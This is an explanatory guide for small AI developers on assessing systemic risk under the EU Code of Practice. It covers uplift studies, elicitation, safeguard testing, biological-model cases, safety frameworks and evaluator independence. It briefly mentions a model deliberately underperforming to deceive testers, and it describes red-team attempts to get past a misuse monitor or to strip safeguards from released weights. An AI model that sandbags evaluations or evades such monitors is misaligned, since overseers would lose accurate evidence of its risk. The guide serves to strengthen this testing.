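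A human-uplift study comes closest to measuring how much the model helps a person, which is what the company wants to know. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a harmless substitute task with either the model or ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare their success rates. These studies need many volunteers. Suppose 40 people work with the invented company's model and 40 without it, and 45% of the first group succeed compared with 30% of the second. The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 6 points to an increase of about 36. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side of the estimate would take about 176 people in each group.

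Few small companies could afford that for every risk. The invented company might run one study, on the scenario where the adviser thinks the model's help would matter most. Or it might decide that it can't rule out a substantial effect and strengthen its safeguards instead. A study of 80 people that finds "no significant uplift" would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Making the results trustworthy

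Appendix 3.1 of the Code sets three requirements for the tests in a full assessment. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test as the developer ran it. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can follow the same method and get consistent results.

The engineers can check much of the internal validity by looking for test questions in the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, and looking for software faults. The specialist checks the marking. For long answers, two specialists should mark the same sample without knowing which version of the model wrote each answer. If they disagree about a quarter of the answers, the company has to fix the marking criteria before it considers a difference of a few points in the scores.

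External validity depends more on the specialist, who can list how the test differs from reality and say whether each difference makes the model look more or less dangerous. For example, a simulated network without defenders makes the model look more dangerous, while a strict time limit can make it look safer. To make the test reproducible, the engineers should save the exact model version, prompts, tools and settings, and have a colleague who didn't run the test repeat part of it.

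### Why weak elicitation hides risk

Most mistakes in running a test lower the score. For example, the model may run out of space or misunderstand the required format. A company that hopes to release the model has little reason to investigate a low score.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to reduce the risk that testers draw out too little of the model's ability, and the risk that the model deceives them by deliberately underperforming. Testers must match the skill and effort of the people in the scenario. Their tests must also reflect how customers will use the model, including the tools customers will connect to it. A junior engineer prompting the model for an afternoon would not adequately test a scenario that involves an experienced criminal group.

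A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). The specialist can judge how much the extra attempts would help an attacker. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, but someone doing laboratory work may spend weeks following a wrong answer before noticing, so ten answers of which only one is right may be of little use to them.

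Some large developers already report this kind of testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies against the appendix. The practices it lists include setting flexible limits on answer length in cyber tests and counting a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A small developer can copy both methods without specialist help, but it needs the specialist to recognise when an answer is nearly right, which often means that better prompting would get the model to a correct one.

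### A score just below the limit

Suppose the invented company has set a limit of 60% on a 100-question cyber test. Its model answers 54 correctly, and the head of research wants to record that it is below the limit. If the questions are a fair sample of the ability, the 95% interval for the score is:

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.54 ± 0.10

That is about 44% to 64%, so the test doesn't show that the model is below the limit. To bring the top of the interval under 60%, the company would need a margin of less than 6 percentage points. At the same score, this takes:

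0.54 × 0.46 × (1.96 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 265 questions

The engineers round this up to 270 and prepare to write 170 more questions. Before they start, the cyber adviser reads the 46 wrong answers. In many of them, the model reasoned sensibly but ran out of space, or gave the right answer in a form the marking software rejected. She allows longer answers, adds a worked example and tells the model to check its work. The model now gets 66 of the same 100 questions right.

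The interval showed that 100 questions were too few to measure the score precisely, which is sampling error. The adviser's prompting showed that the original test also had weak elicitation, so it had measured less than the model could do. Extra questions would have fixed only the sampling error. With 270 questions and the old prompt, the company would probably have got an interval of about 48% to just under 60%. It would have reported, with much more confidence, that a model capable of 66% was below the limit.

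The engineers can check whether the improvement is just luck by comparing the answers one by one. Suppose 17 questions changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. If the new prompt made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 60 times. But if the adviser had tried 20 prompts and kept the best, some of the gain could still be luck. The company could use the original 100 questions to choose a prompt and the 170 new ones to measure the score.

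The new result has an interval of about 57% to 75%, so the test doesn't prove that the model is above the limit either. The company should still treat the limit as reached, because it needs evidence that the risk is acceptable before it releases the model, and it no longer has that evidence.

### Comparing the results with the limits

Under the Code, the limits for the four named risks are tiers, each describing a level of ability that the developer can measure. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what to do if the model improves.

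Managers can learn very little from a test score alone, so the specialist and the engineers should write a short joint finding on which tier the model has reached, what a person could do with a model at that level, and how wrong the result might be. At the invented company, the finding on cyber might read: "The model probably gets more than 60% of these questions right. We think it could help a novice with the second stage of the hospital attack, but we have not tested this against an active defender." The managers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as described in the previous section.

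Signatories also judge the overall risk, which no single specialist may be able to see. A cyber tester might find that the model struggles to get into a well-protected network, and a social scientist might find that it writes unusually persuasive messages. An attacker could use those messages to get an employee's password. The company should bring its advisers together for an hour before they finish their findings, and ask each which of the others' results would change their own.

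### Testing the safeguards

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor what users ask, or limit who has access. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have found ways around them, and whether they are likely to become less effective. The more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly signatories must test it.

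The engineers who designed the safeguard are often the wrong people to attack it, because they tend to try the attacks they designed it to stop. The specialist should get time to attack it first without knowing the details, then with full knowledge of the design. She should also check that it doesn't block legitimate users, such as the hospital's own security staff.

Suppose the invented company adds a monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests, and the adviser fails in 300 attempts to get past it. As a rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of attempts, which is 1% here. At that rate, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. The company would do better to combine the monitor with a rule that suspends accounts after several blocked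 requests, and to test the two together.

If the example company planned to publish the weights, it could not rely on the monitor, and the adviser would have to try to remove the safeguards and then test the resulting version. The company returns to the first step after any substantial change, because a new safeguard or a restricted release can alter the scenarios as well as the scores.

### What happened with ESM3 and Evo

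Few public accounts describe outside specialists helping small or academic developers with risk assessment. The best-documented cases involve biological models, and even the accounts of these give little detail about what the specialists changed.

The start-up EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a model that designs proteins. In its announcement of the model, *ESM3*, the company promised to evaluate the risks of its models before public deployment. It built versions with up to 98 billion parameters and published the weights of one with 1.4 billion. Before training the open version, it removed 10.6 million protein sequences that resembled viruses or listed dangerous organisms and toxins. It also removed 14% of the keywords that users could have given the model as instructions.

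The company compared the open model with one trained using the same amount of computing but without the filtering. On a test of predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation with laboratory results from 0.28 to 0.17. For other proteins, the correlation hardly changed (0.46 to 0.45). On a test of predicting the structures of viral proteins, the score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so the safeguard looks much stronger on the mutation test. An outside specialist could help by judging which ability matters more for misuse.

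EvolutionaryScale then asked experts from the scientific community to review the risks and benefits of releasing the open model. It gave them access to the model and a detailed report on its tests. All of them concluded that the benefits greatly outweighed the potential risks, and the company released the model. In its account of the review, the company doesn't say how many experts took part, whether any specialised in biosecurity, or whether they suggested changes. The experts reviewed the model after the company had chosen and tested its safeguards, so they seem to have confirmed the assessment without changing it.

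The company did this largely voluntarily. The largest ESM3 model was trained with about a tenth of the computing power above which the EU presumes systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the AI Act is ambiguous about whether biological models count as general-purpose, and that ESM3 meets many of the criteria for systemic risk.

Specialists were involved earlier with Evo, a family of models that read and write DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed the models with academic partners. According to Arc Institute's *Evo*, Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor at Stanford, and two junior colleagues investigated the ethics and safety of the first model, examining potential risks and setting out precautions. All three also co-authored the paper on the model and, later, *AI and biosecurity* (2024),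 which argues that scientists have an ethical duty to consider how others might misuse such work. In the terms used earlier, they were advisers rather than independent evaluators.

The developers of Evo 2, released in February 2025, left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, as they had left out such viruses for the first model. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) credits Hernandez-Boussard's group with helping the team develop and deploy the model responsibly. It doesn't say whether the group proposed the exclusion, helped carry it out or worked on something else. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

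Arc also said it had ensured that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. Outside researchers tested this claim in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025), about eight months after the release and after Arc had published the weights. Princeton CITP's summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, concludes that filtering the training data is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

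Some academic developers assess their models themselves. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral genomes, judges the model's biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That judgment may be right, but the share of the training data is an indirect guide to what a model can do, and a specialist would probably have asked for a direct test.

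None of these developers published versions of its assessment from both before and after the specialists' advice. Confidentiality may explain some of this, and researchers rarely publish drafts. The cases show that small and academic teams can get specialists to take part, and that removing training data can measurably weaken a model in a sensitive area, but they are poor evidence that outside advice leads to better decisions.

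### How these assessments go wrong

A common failure is to produce a list of hazards that would fit any model. The adviser supplies a standard list, the engineers approve it, and nobody mentions the company's tools, customers or release plan. A quick check is to replace the model's name in the list with that of a competitor's model. If every scenario still makes sense, the company has probably not assessed its own model. Another sign is that the workshop did not change the list.

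Developers also choose tests because they are easy to get. A company's engineers might download three well-known benchmarks that all measure textbook knowledge, and leave the hardest stage of the scenario untested. This problem is easy to miss in a finished report because the tests may be good and the scores accurate. The company can catch it by listing the stages of the scenario and writing next to each one the tests that cover it. If no suitable test exists for a stage, the company should record the gap and allow a wider safety margin.

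Sometimes the specialist never tests the system that customers will use. For example, she tests the model alone in March, the company adds web search and code execution in April, and it relies on her March results for the May release. Signs of this problem include a version number in her report that doesn't match the release, or a description of the set-up that omits the system prompt and tools. She needs to test both the finished product and the version with the fewest safeguards.

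The most serious failure is getting the results after the company has decided to launch. This can happen even when testing finishes before the launch, if the company has already announced the date, signed up customers and written the press release. A manager who asks "what do we need to say about these results?" has probably already decided. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for evaluating biological models before their developers release them. The invented company could keep its launch date provisional until the non-executive director has read the joint findings. If the sales team needs an earlier date, it can offer customers a hosted trial of an older model.

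## Writing the safety framework and the model report

A developer writes its safety framework before it knows how a model will perform, and its model report afterwards. A skilled outside adviser can draft much of both, but can easily write promises that nobody in the company has understood and claims that nobody has checked.

### What the framework contains

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree in Commitment 1 to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework describes in general how the company assesses and reduces risk, and also has the following parts, illustrated with examples for the invented company.

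| Part | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | When it will run quick tests between full assessments, and why then | Whenever training compute has doubled, and before the model gets a new tool |
| Risk limits | The tiers for each risk, and why they keep the risk acceptable | No more than 59 correct answers on the 200-question biology test |
| Safeguards for each tier | What must be in place once a model reaches it | Above the biology limit, hosted access only, with monitoring |
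| Forecast | When it expects a model to exceed the highest tier its models have reached | A 50% chance within 18 months |
| Outside influence | Whether and how outsiders affect the decision to proceed | The non-executive director reads the adviser's opinion first |
| Responsibilities | Who manages, monitors and oversees the risks | The four roles described earlier |
| Updates | How it revises and approves the framework | Board approval and a log of changes |

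Justifying the limits is usually the hardest part. "We set the limit at 30% on expert advice" gives a reader no reasoning to examine. The invented company could instead write that biology graduates with no laboratory experience averaged 45% on the same questions, and that it set the limit at two thirds of their score because its testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. A reader could then dispute specific choices, for example by arguing that two thirds is too high or that graduates are the wrong comparison.

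The forecast can be a range or a set of probabilities. The engineers should base it on everything they plan to do to the model. Even if the company can't afford to train another model, it shouldn't assume that nothing will change, because further training could take its present model past a tier.

In the yearly review of the framework, signatories consider whether it will suit the models they expect to develop and sell over the next 12 months. They also list any times they failed to follow it, explain why, and plan how to prevent a repeat. If the invented company skipped a quick test because its engineer was on holiday, it should say so in the review.

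### What the model report contains

Commitment 7 covers the model report, which has five main parts. The last column suggests who at the invented company should write the first draft.

| Part | Main contents | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Description and intended behaviour | How the company built the model, what it can do, how people will use it, which versions are on sale, which instructions take priority, and the system prompt | Engineers |
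| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine those reasons, and how the company decided | Head of research and chief operating officer |
| Assessment and safeguards | The risks, assumptions, estimates and test results, the safeguards and their limitations, security, and development plans for the next six months | Adviser and engineers |
| External reports | Reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, and why the company chose those evaluators or had none | Chief operating officer |
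| Changes to the wider risk | Anything about the model that affects risk more generally, such as a much cheaper way to train | Engineers |

The third part is the longest. Signatories include every test result relevant to understanding the risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human scores where they can. They also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full ability. The difference shows how much the company relies on its safeguards.

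The reasons for proceeding should follow from that comparison. In the earlier example, the invented company's model reached its biology limit, and the company released a hosted version with stronger safeguards. The company could explain that decision by writing, "The model can give a novice useful help with laboratory work. We consider a hosted release acceptable because our adviser found no reliable way around the safeguards, and because we can suspend users and withdraw the model." It would misdescribe the decision if it wrote, "Experts reviewed the model and found it safe."

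This version makes it fairly easy to see when the reasons would fail, such as when someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards or steals the weights, or when the company lets customers train the model further. The company should name a person to watch for each of these events, because a signatory has to update the report when one happens.

### Five random samples

The five random samples let outsiders judge whether a score measures what the developer thinks it measures. An engineer should pick them with a random number generator, record how she did it, and not replace any that are embarrassing. If another answer is important for understanding a risk, the developer adds it to the five. Some samples may contain dangerous details, so the developer should send the report through a secure channel. It can remove those details from any public summary, but the AI Office receives the full text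 unless national security law requires redactions.

Five is a small number. If the marking software had wrongly scored 10% of the answers, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The samples would miss the problem more often than not. It would take 29 samples to have a 95% chance of including an example of it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the company should save every answer.

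### External reports and updates

Signatories attach or link to any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators control publication, and the developer doesn't have to agree with the reports it attaches. The adviser's own work should not be included, because it would look more independent than it is.

A signatory must also update its report when the model, its uses or the available tests change enough to undermine the reasons it originally gave. If the signatory is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the change to customers. If adding web search materially changes what the invented company's model can do, its engineers may need several weeks of testing first, even though the company might consider it an ordinary product decision.

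Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The invented company sells only one model, so that model is its most capable.

### What smaller companies may shorten

The only relief for SMEs and SMCs on the model report is that they may reduce its level of detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". Commitment 1 contains no similar provision for the framework, though a company with one model and one product will have less to describe.

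The invented company could describe its architecture in half a page, summarise minor tests in a table and discuss unlikely risks briefly. Any signatory can also refer to information it has already given the AI Office, or write one report for several models that can only be understood together.

The relief lets the company give less detail, but not leave out a whole part. The company still has to explain why the risks are acceptable, report the relevant results and provide the samples. It also has to explain how its size justifies any shortening. "We have one safety engineer, so we describe the 12 minor tests in a table" is a reasonable explanation. The relief doesn't cover leaving out a test because its result was awkward, since that has nothing to do with the company's capacity.

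### How an adviser can draft without taking over

The adviser should begin with interviews. At the invented company, she could spend 45 minutes each with the head of research, the engineers responsible for data, testing and security, and a product manager. She should ask what happened the last time they did something. For example, she could ask "Who last got access to the weights, and who approved it?", because people tend to answer "How do you control access to the weights?" by describing the policy rather than the practice. She should interview people separately so that she can see where their answers differ.

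She then puts what she has learned into a template but leaves blanks for anything the company has to decide, including the limits, the reasons for proceeding, the names of those responsible and the dates. She can explain the options in notes beside a blank, but if she fills it with a plausible suggestion, busy managers will probably leave it there.

Every factual claim in the draft gets a number and a source, such as a test log, an account list or a dated interview. An engineer who didn't supply the claim checks it against the source. The table below shows how this might change some sentences in the invented company's report.

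| First draft | What the engineer finds | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "We removed dangerous biology documents from the training data." | The filter removed 41,000 documents, but nobody measured what it missed | "Our filter removed 41,000 documents. In a sample of 500 remaining biology documents, our adviser found two it should have removed." |
| "Only staff who need the weights can access them." | 23 people have access, and four of them have changed jobs | "19 staff have access. We removed four outdated accounts on 3 March and now check the list monthly." |
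| "We tested the released model." | The tests used a version saved three weeks earlier | "We tested a version from three weeks before release and repeated the two most important tests on the final one." |

To correct the second and third sentences, the company had to change what it did as well as rewrite the text. If nobody can find a source for the claim, it should be removed or labeled as an assumption.

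If each claim takes ten minutes to check, an engineer can check a report with 150 factual claims in only 25 hours, or a little over three working days. The company should schedule this work before the final week, when people are most likely to approve claims without opening the sources.

The managers should write their own reasons for proceeding, even if they write badly. The adviser can correct scientific errors and ask about gaps, but she shouldn't polish the argument until it sounds more certain than the managers are.

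### Using METR's example framework

A company can save a lot of time by starting from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is separate from the template for developers behind the frontier. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical frontier developer and based it mainly on the Code. Anyone may copy and edit it. The November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53 and has a key showing which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or neither. The invented company isn't covered by SB 53, so its adviser could use the key to find passages to cut.

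METR presents the document only as an example. It warns that it doesn't believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and wouldn't necessarily recommend the contents if regulation didn't require them. A signatory that copied the text unchanged would therefore struggle to claim that its framework was state of the art.

The blanks are the most useful part for a newcomer because a company has to think before it can fill them in. In the August 2025 version, METR leaves blanks for the probability that a model will exceed a tier, the number of months, the reasons for the estimate, and the limit for harmful manipulation.

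The completed passages need more caution. METR's sample cyber tier applies to a model that succeeds half the time at offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Its biological tier applies to models that perform about as well on relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all from 2025. A company several months behind today's leaders could already have a model at that level. METR also notes that the safeguards it lists for each tier may not be enough.

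Some of the promises in METR's example are far beyond a small company's means. Before releasing a model at the biological tier, the example's developer promises to verify that attackers can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past all the safeguards, in thousands of hours of trying. Even 2,000 hours is more than a year's work for one person. If the invented company copied that sentence without noticing, it would be making a promise it almost certainly couldn't keep. The engineer who checks the factual claims should also ask who will carry out each promise, and with what time and money.

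### Turning a vague sentence into a commitment

Suppose the adviser finds this sentence in the invented company's first draft: "We will carry out appropriate evaluations before major releases and take suitable measures if we identify significant risks." The company could run almost any test, ignore almost any result and still say that it had kept its word. She suggests replacing it with:

"Before every release, the safety engineer will run our 20-task network attack test on the version we plan to sell and on the version with the fewest safeguards, allowing ten attempts at each task. If either version completes eight or more tasks, we will not release the model until an outside cyber specialist has attacked its safeguards and the non-executive director has approved the release in writing."

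An auditor could check this using the test log, the specialist's report and the date of the approval. The managers would also find it harder to persuade themselves, in the week before a launch, that a result wasn't significant.

A precise promise can become outdated, though. Once other companies' models routinely complete all 20 tasks, the test may no longer measure anything useful, even though the framework still requires it. The invented company could add to its framework that it may replace the test if the specialist confirms in writing that the new one is at least as demanding, and that it will record the reason in the change log.

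Companies also prefer vague language for a less respectable reason, which is that it makes them harder to accuse of breaking a commitment. A small company can reduce this worry by making fewer commitments, and ten it can keep are more useful than 40 borrowed from a large developer.

### G42's framework and what followed

G42 is the clearest public example of a company that had outside help with its framework. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published the framework in February 2025. According to G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its teams worked intensively on the document with SaferAI and METR. There seems to be no public account of who wrote which parts. G42 is a large group of companies, so its experience is only a rough guide for a company with 60 staff.

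In its launch announcement, G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews, a transparency report and a governance board of four named executives. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) adds that the company would use outside safety experts in its risk analysis and introduce the framework in phases. La Ragione's *G42 Publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* reports that G42 also launched an open evaluation platform, the X-Risks Leaderboard, to put the framework into practice.

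| Promise | Public evidence of what happened |
|---|---|
| A governance board to oversee compliance, safety and incidents | The October 2025 report describes a committee for frontier AI and sensitive uses, with similar duties |
| A transparency report | G42 published the first in October 2025 and plans to update it annually |
| Annual external reviews | It is unclear whether the first has taken place |

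The transparency report is the best evidence that G42 kept its commitments. It came out eight months after the framework and covers the company's general approach to responsible AI. In it, G42 describes a committee that approves frontier and other high-risk uses, checks compliance and plans for incidents. This may be the promised board under a new name, or a body that absorbed it. A separate review committee can halt projects. The company's highest oversight body on responsible AI had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little by then.

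The external reviews are harder to assess. If the first was due a year after publication, it would have fallen in February 2026, after the transparency report. G42 mentions annual transparency reports on its public page about the framework, but not the external reviews. To assess a review, outsiders would need to know who carried it out, what the reviewer examined and what G42 changed as a result.

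All four board members were G42 executives, and the board's leader, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, according to La Ragione. Inception is a G42 company that builds AI models and products, so Jackson might have had to restrain a business he ran. Even good outside help with a framework can't remove such a conflict unless the company agrees to appoint someone else.

### How twelve frameworks scored

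*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including G42, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas, and a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher did the first scoring for three areas and another for the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

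The table shows G42 and three other companies outside the group of leading developers: Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Naver is not a small company.

| Framework | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
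| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

G42 came third overall, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). Most of its advantage comes from governance, where it scored 90% both for its risk committee and for promising annual external audits. Without governance, its average would be just under 20%, and it would fall to fifth. Its framework describes safeguards in detail for the first three of its four levels, but not for the highest.

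The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard. They took off marks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave a company free to do nothing. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would reach only 51%. Even the low-scoring frameworks have passages worth copying. Cohere has the clearest method of any company for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, and Naver commits to testing its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

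A high score doesn't show that a company is safe. The researchers assessed only what companies had written, so a company that broke its promises could outscore one with better practices and a shorter document. They also checked whether a company had set a limit, but not whether the limit was sensible. A difference of a few points between companies means little, because the scores involve judgement and the study gives two figures for G42's promise of internal audits, 25% in one place and 10% in another.

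Help from SaferAI and METR may not fully explain G42's score. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, as they disclose, and took their criteria from a risk-management approach that SaferAI's founder had helped develop. G42's framework might therefore score well partly because SaferAI helped both to write it and to set the test. This could happen without favouritism, since advisers naturally recommend what they think is important.

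Independent scoring would remove that problem but leave others. A company that asks for help may already care more about safety than one that doesn't, or have more money to spend on it. Nobody has published a version of G42's framework from before the advice, so we can't tell what the advisers changed. For a fair comparison, we would also need to know which of the other eleven companies had help.

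### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the British government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case completed the year before the crash should have identified the danger, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

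The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the first two phases of the safety case under contract. Haddon-Cave found that it left about 40% of the hazards unresolved ("open") and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague note that more work was needed. BAE Systems nevertheless presented the work as complete when it handed it over in 2004, and he concluded that it had deliberately not told its customer how much remained.

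The Ministry of Defence's project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully. Instead, it put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and accepted the contractor's work without checking it. The defence technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to act as an independent adviser, didn't read the reports properly either, and it supported the result. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

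The first page of an adviser's report should list the questions that remain open, and the developer's managers should go through that list before they accept the work or pay the final instalment. At the invented company, the adviser might have to write: "We identified 30 hazards, tested for 18 and have not assessed 12." Someone also has to confirm that each reviewer has read the document. The simplest way is to ask each reviewer for the argument's weakest point and its page number.

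The argument that a model must be safe because other developers have released stronger ones resembles the belief that an old aircraft must be safe. Both conclusions may be true, but people who already believe something is safe tend not to look hard for evidence that it isn't.

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the organisation that runs the equipment together with the people who use it. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that writers wouldn't start by assuming the equipment was safe. The invented company can follow most of this by having its managers write the argument and its engineers check the facts. But the Code specifies much of the report's content, which limits how short it can be.

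Other lessons transfer less well. The Nimrod's assessors could inspect the aircraft, see how close the fuel was to the duct, and study decades of maintenance records. Nobody can find a language model's dangerous abilities by inspecting it in the same way, and a new model has no service history. The Nimrod's fuel hazard was also accidental, whereas people who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its safety case and can learn from each other's attempts. An AI developer could therefore do everything that the Nimrod teams failed to do and still miss a serious risk.

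## Getting an independent check after taking advice

An adviser who helped write a risk assessment should not also certify it. The Nimrod's supposedly independent adviser failed because it hadn't read the reports properly, but a checker who reads every page can also fail if they have a stake in the answer. The invented company's biosecurity adviser knows the assessment better than any other outsider, but she also has the most reason to think it is good.

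### Self-review, money and access

Three things can bias a checker, and each needs a different remedy.

One is self-review. If the adviser chose the wrong step of an attack to test, as in the earlier virus example, and the company later asks her to check that choice, she will probably approve it for the same reasons she made it. She could miss the mistake even if she is honest and has no pay or future work at stake.

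Another problem is that the checker may depend on the client's money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The danger grows with the share of the checker's income that comes from the client. A fee of 80,000 euros is 2% of the income of an organisation that earns 4 million a year, but half the income of a two-person firm that earns 160,000. Checkers may also own shares in the developer or hope to work there.

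The third is wanting future access to the developer's models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also accept poor conditions. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but received only four. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

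Evaluators' fear of losing access should be less of a problem for the invented company. An evaluator that offends OpenAI may lose the chance to study one of the world's most capable models, but it would lose very little by offending a company with 60 staff. The company can therefore get a frank opinion more easily, though it will have more trouble persuading anyone to spend a month on its model, because evaluators have less to gain from studying it.

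### What the EU's Code requires

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise in Appendix 3.5 to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required. A company can decline to sign the Code, but one that signs can skip the outside evaluation only if its model passes the "similarly safe or safer" comparison for that risk, or if the company searches properly and can't appoint anyone qualified.

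The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. This seems to allow a developer to pay an evaluator, provided the evaluator doesn't depend on the money, but the Code sets no percentage at which payment becomes dependence. The definition also doesn't mention earlier advice, so an adviser whose contract had ended might technically be able to check her own work. The invented company should therefore adopt a stricter rule.

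The evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer has to give it the same quality of access, time and resources as an internal team would get. The developer also needs express permission to store or analyse the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies. Otherwise its engineers could learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

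To rely on the exception for a failed search, the company has to start looking early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Code's example of an early effort is a public call open for 20 business days. In the timetable given earlier, a call that opens at the start of week 18 closes at the end of week 15, which leaves enough time to sign a contract and test the model. A call that opens in week 6 closes at the end of week 3, too late for a 20-day evaluation.

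If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the model report how it met the conditions for the exception. The Code doesn't specify how much to allow. The invented company could decide in advance to lower the limit on its 200-question biology test from 60 correct answers to 45 if it has no evaluator.

The AI Office may help small companies find someone to do an independent check, but it doesn't have to. The example company should therefore write to the office in week 18, keep looking while it waits for a reply, and save the correspondence as evidence of its search.

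Signatories publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators who get free access after release, and promise not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. A small company could get more checks cheaply this way, since a university group might want to study the model without being paid.

### Stricter rules for other checkers

EU law is stricter about the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. Article 31 of the AI Act bars these "notified bodies" from helping to design or develop such systems, and from anything else that might compromise their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The ban doesn't cover evaluators of general-purpose models. Notified bodies usually certify against published standards, and many other consultants can help manufacturers with those, so a ban on consultancy causes fewer problems there than it would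 in a field with only a few experts.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance. A developer that might come under this law, or under California's SB 813 or AB 1405, should ask a lawyer before hiring an adviser or auditor whether the same party could act as both.

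Six of the largest companies, including Google and OpenAI, have also voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement doesn't bind the invented company, but the company will probably have to compete with them for the same few specialists.

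### An experiment with pollution auditors

Many of these rules assume that checkers become less honest when their clients choose and pay them. Economists tested this in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

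About half the plants kept hiring auditors as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

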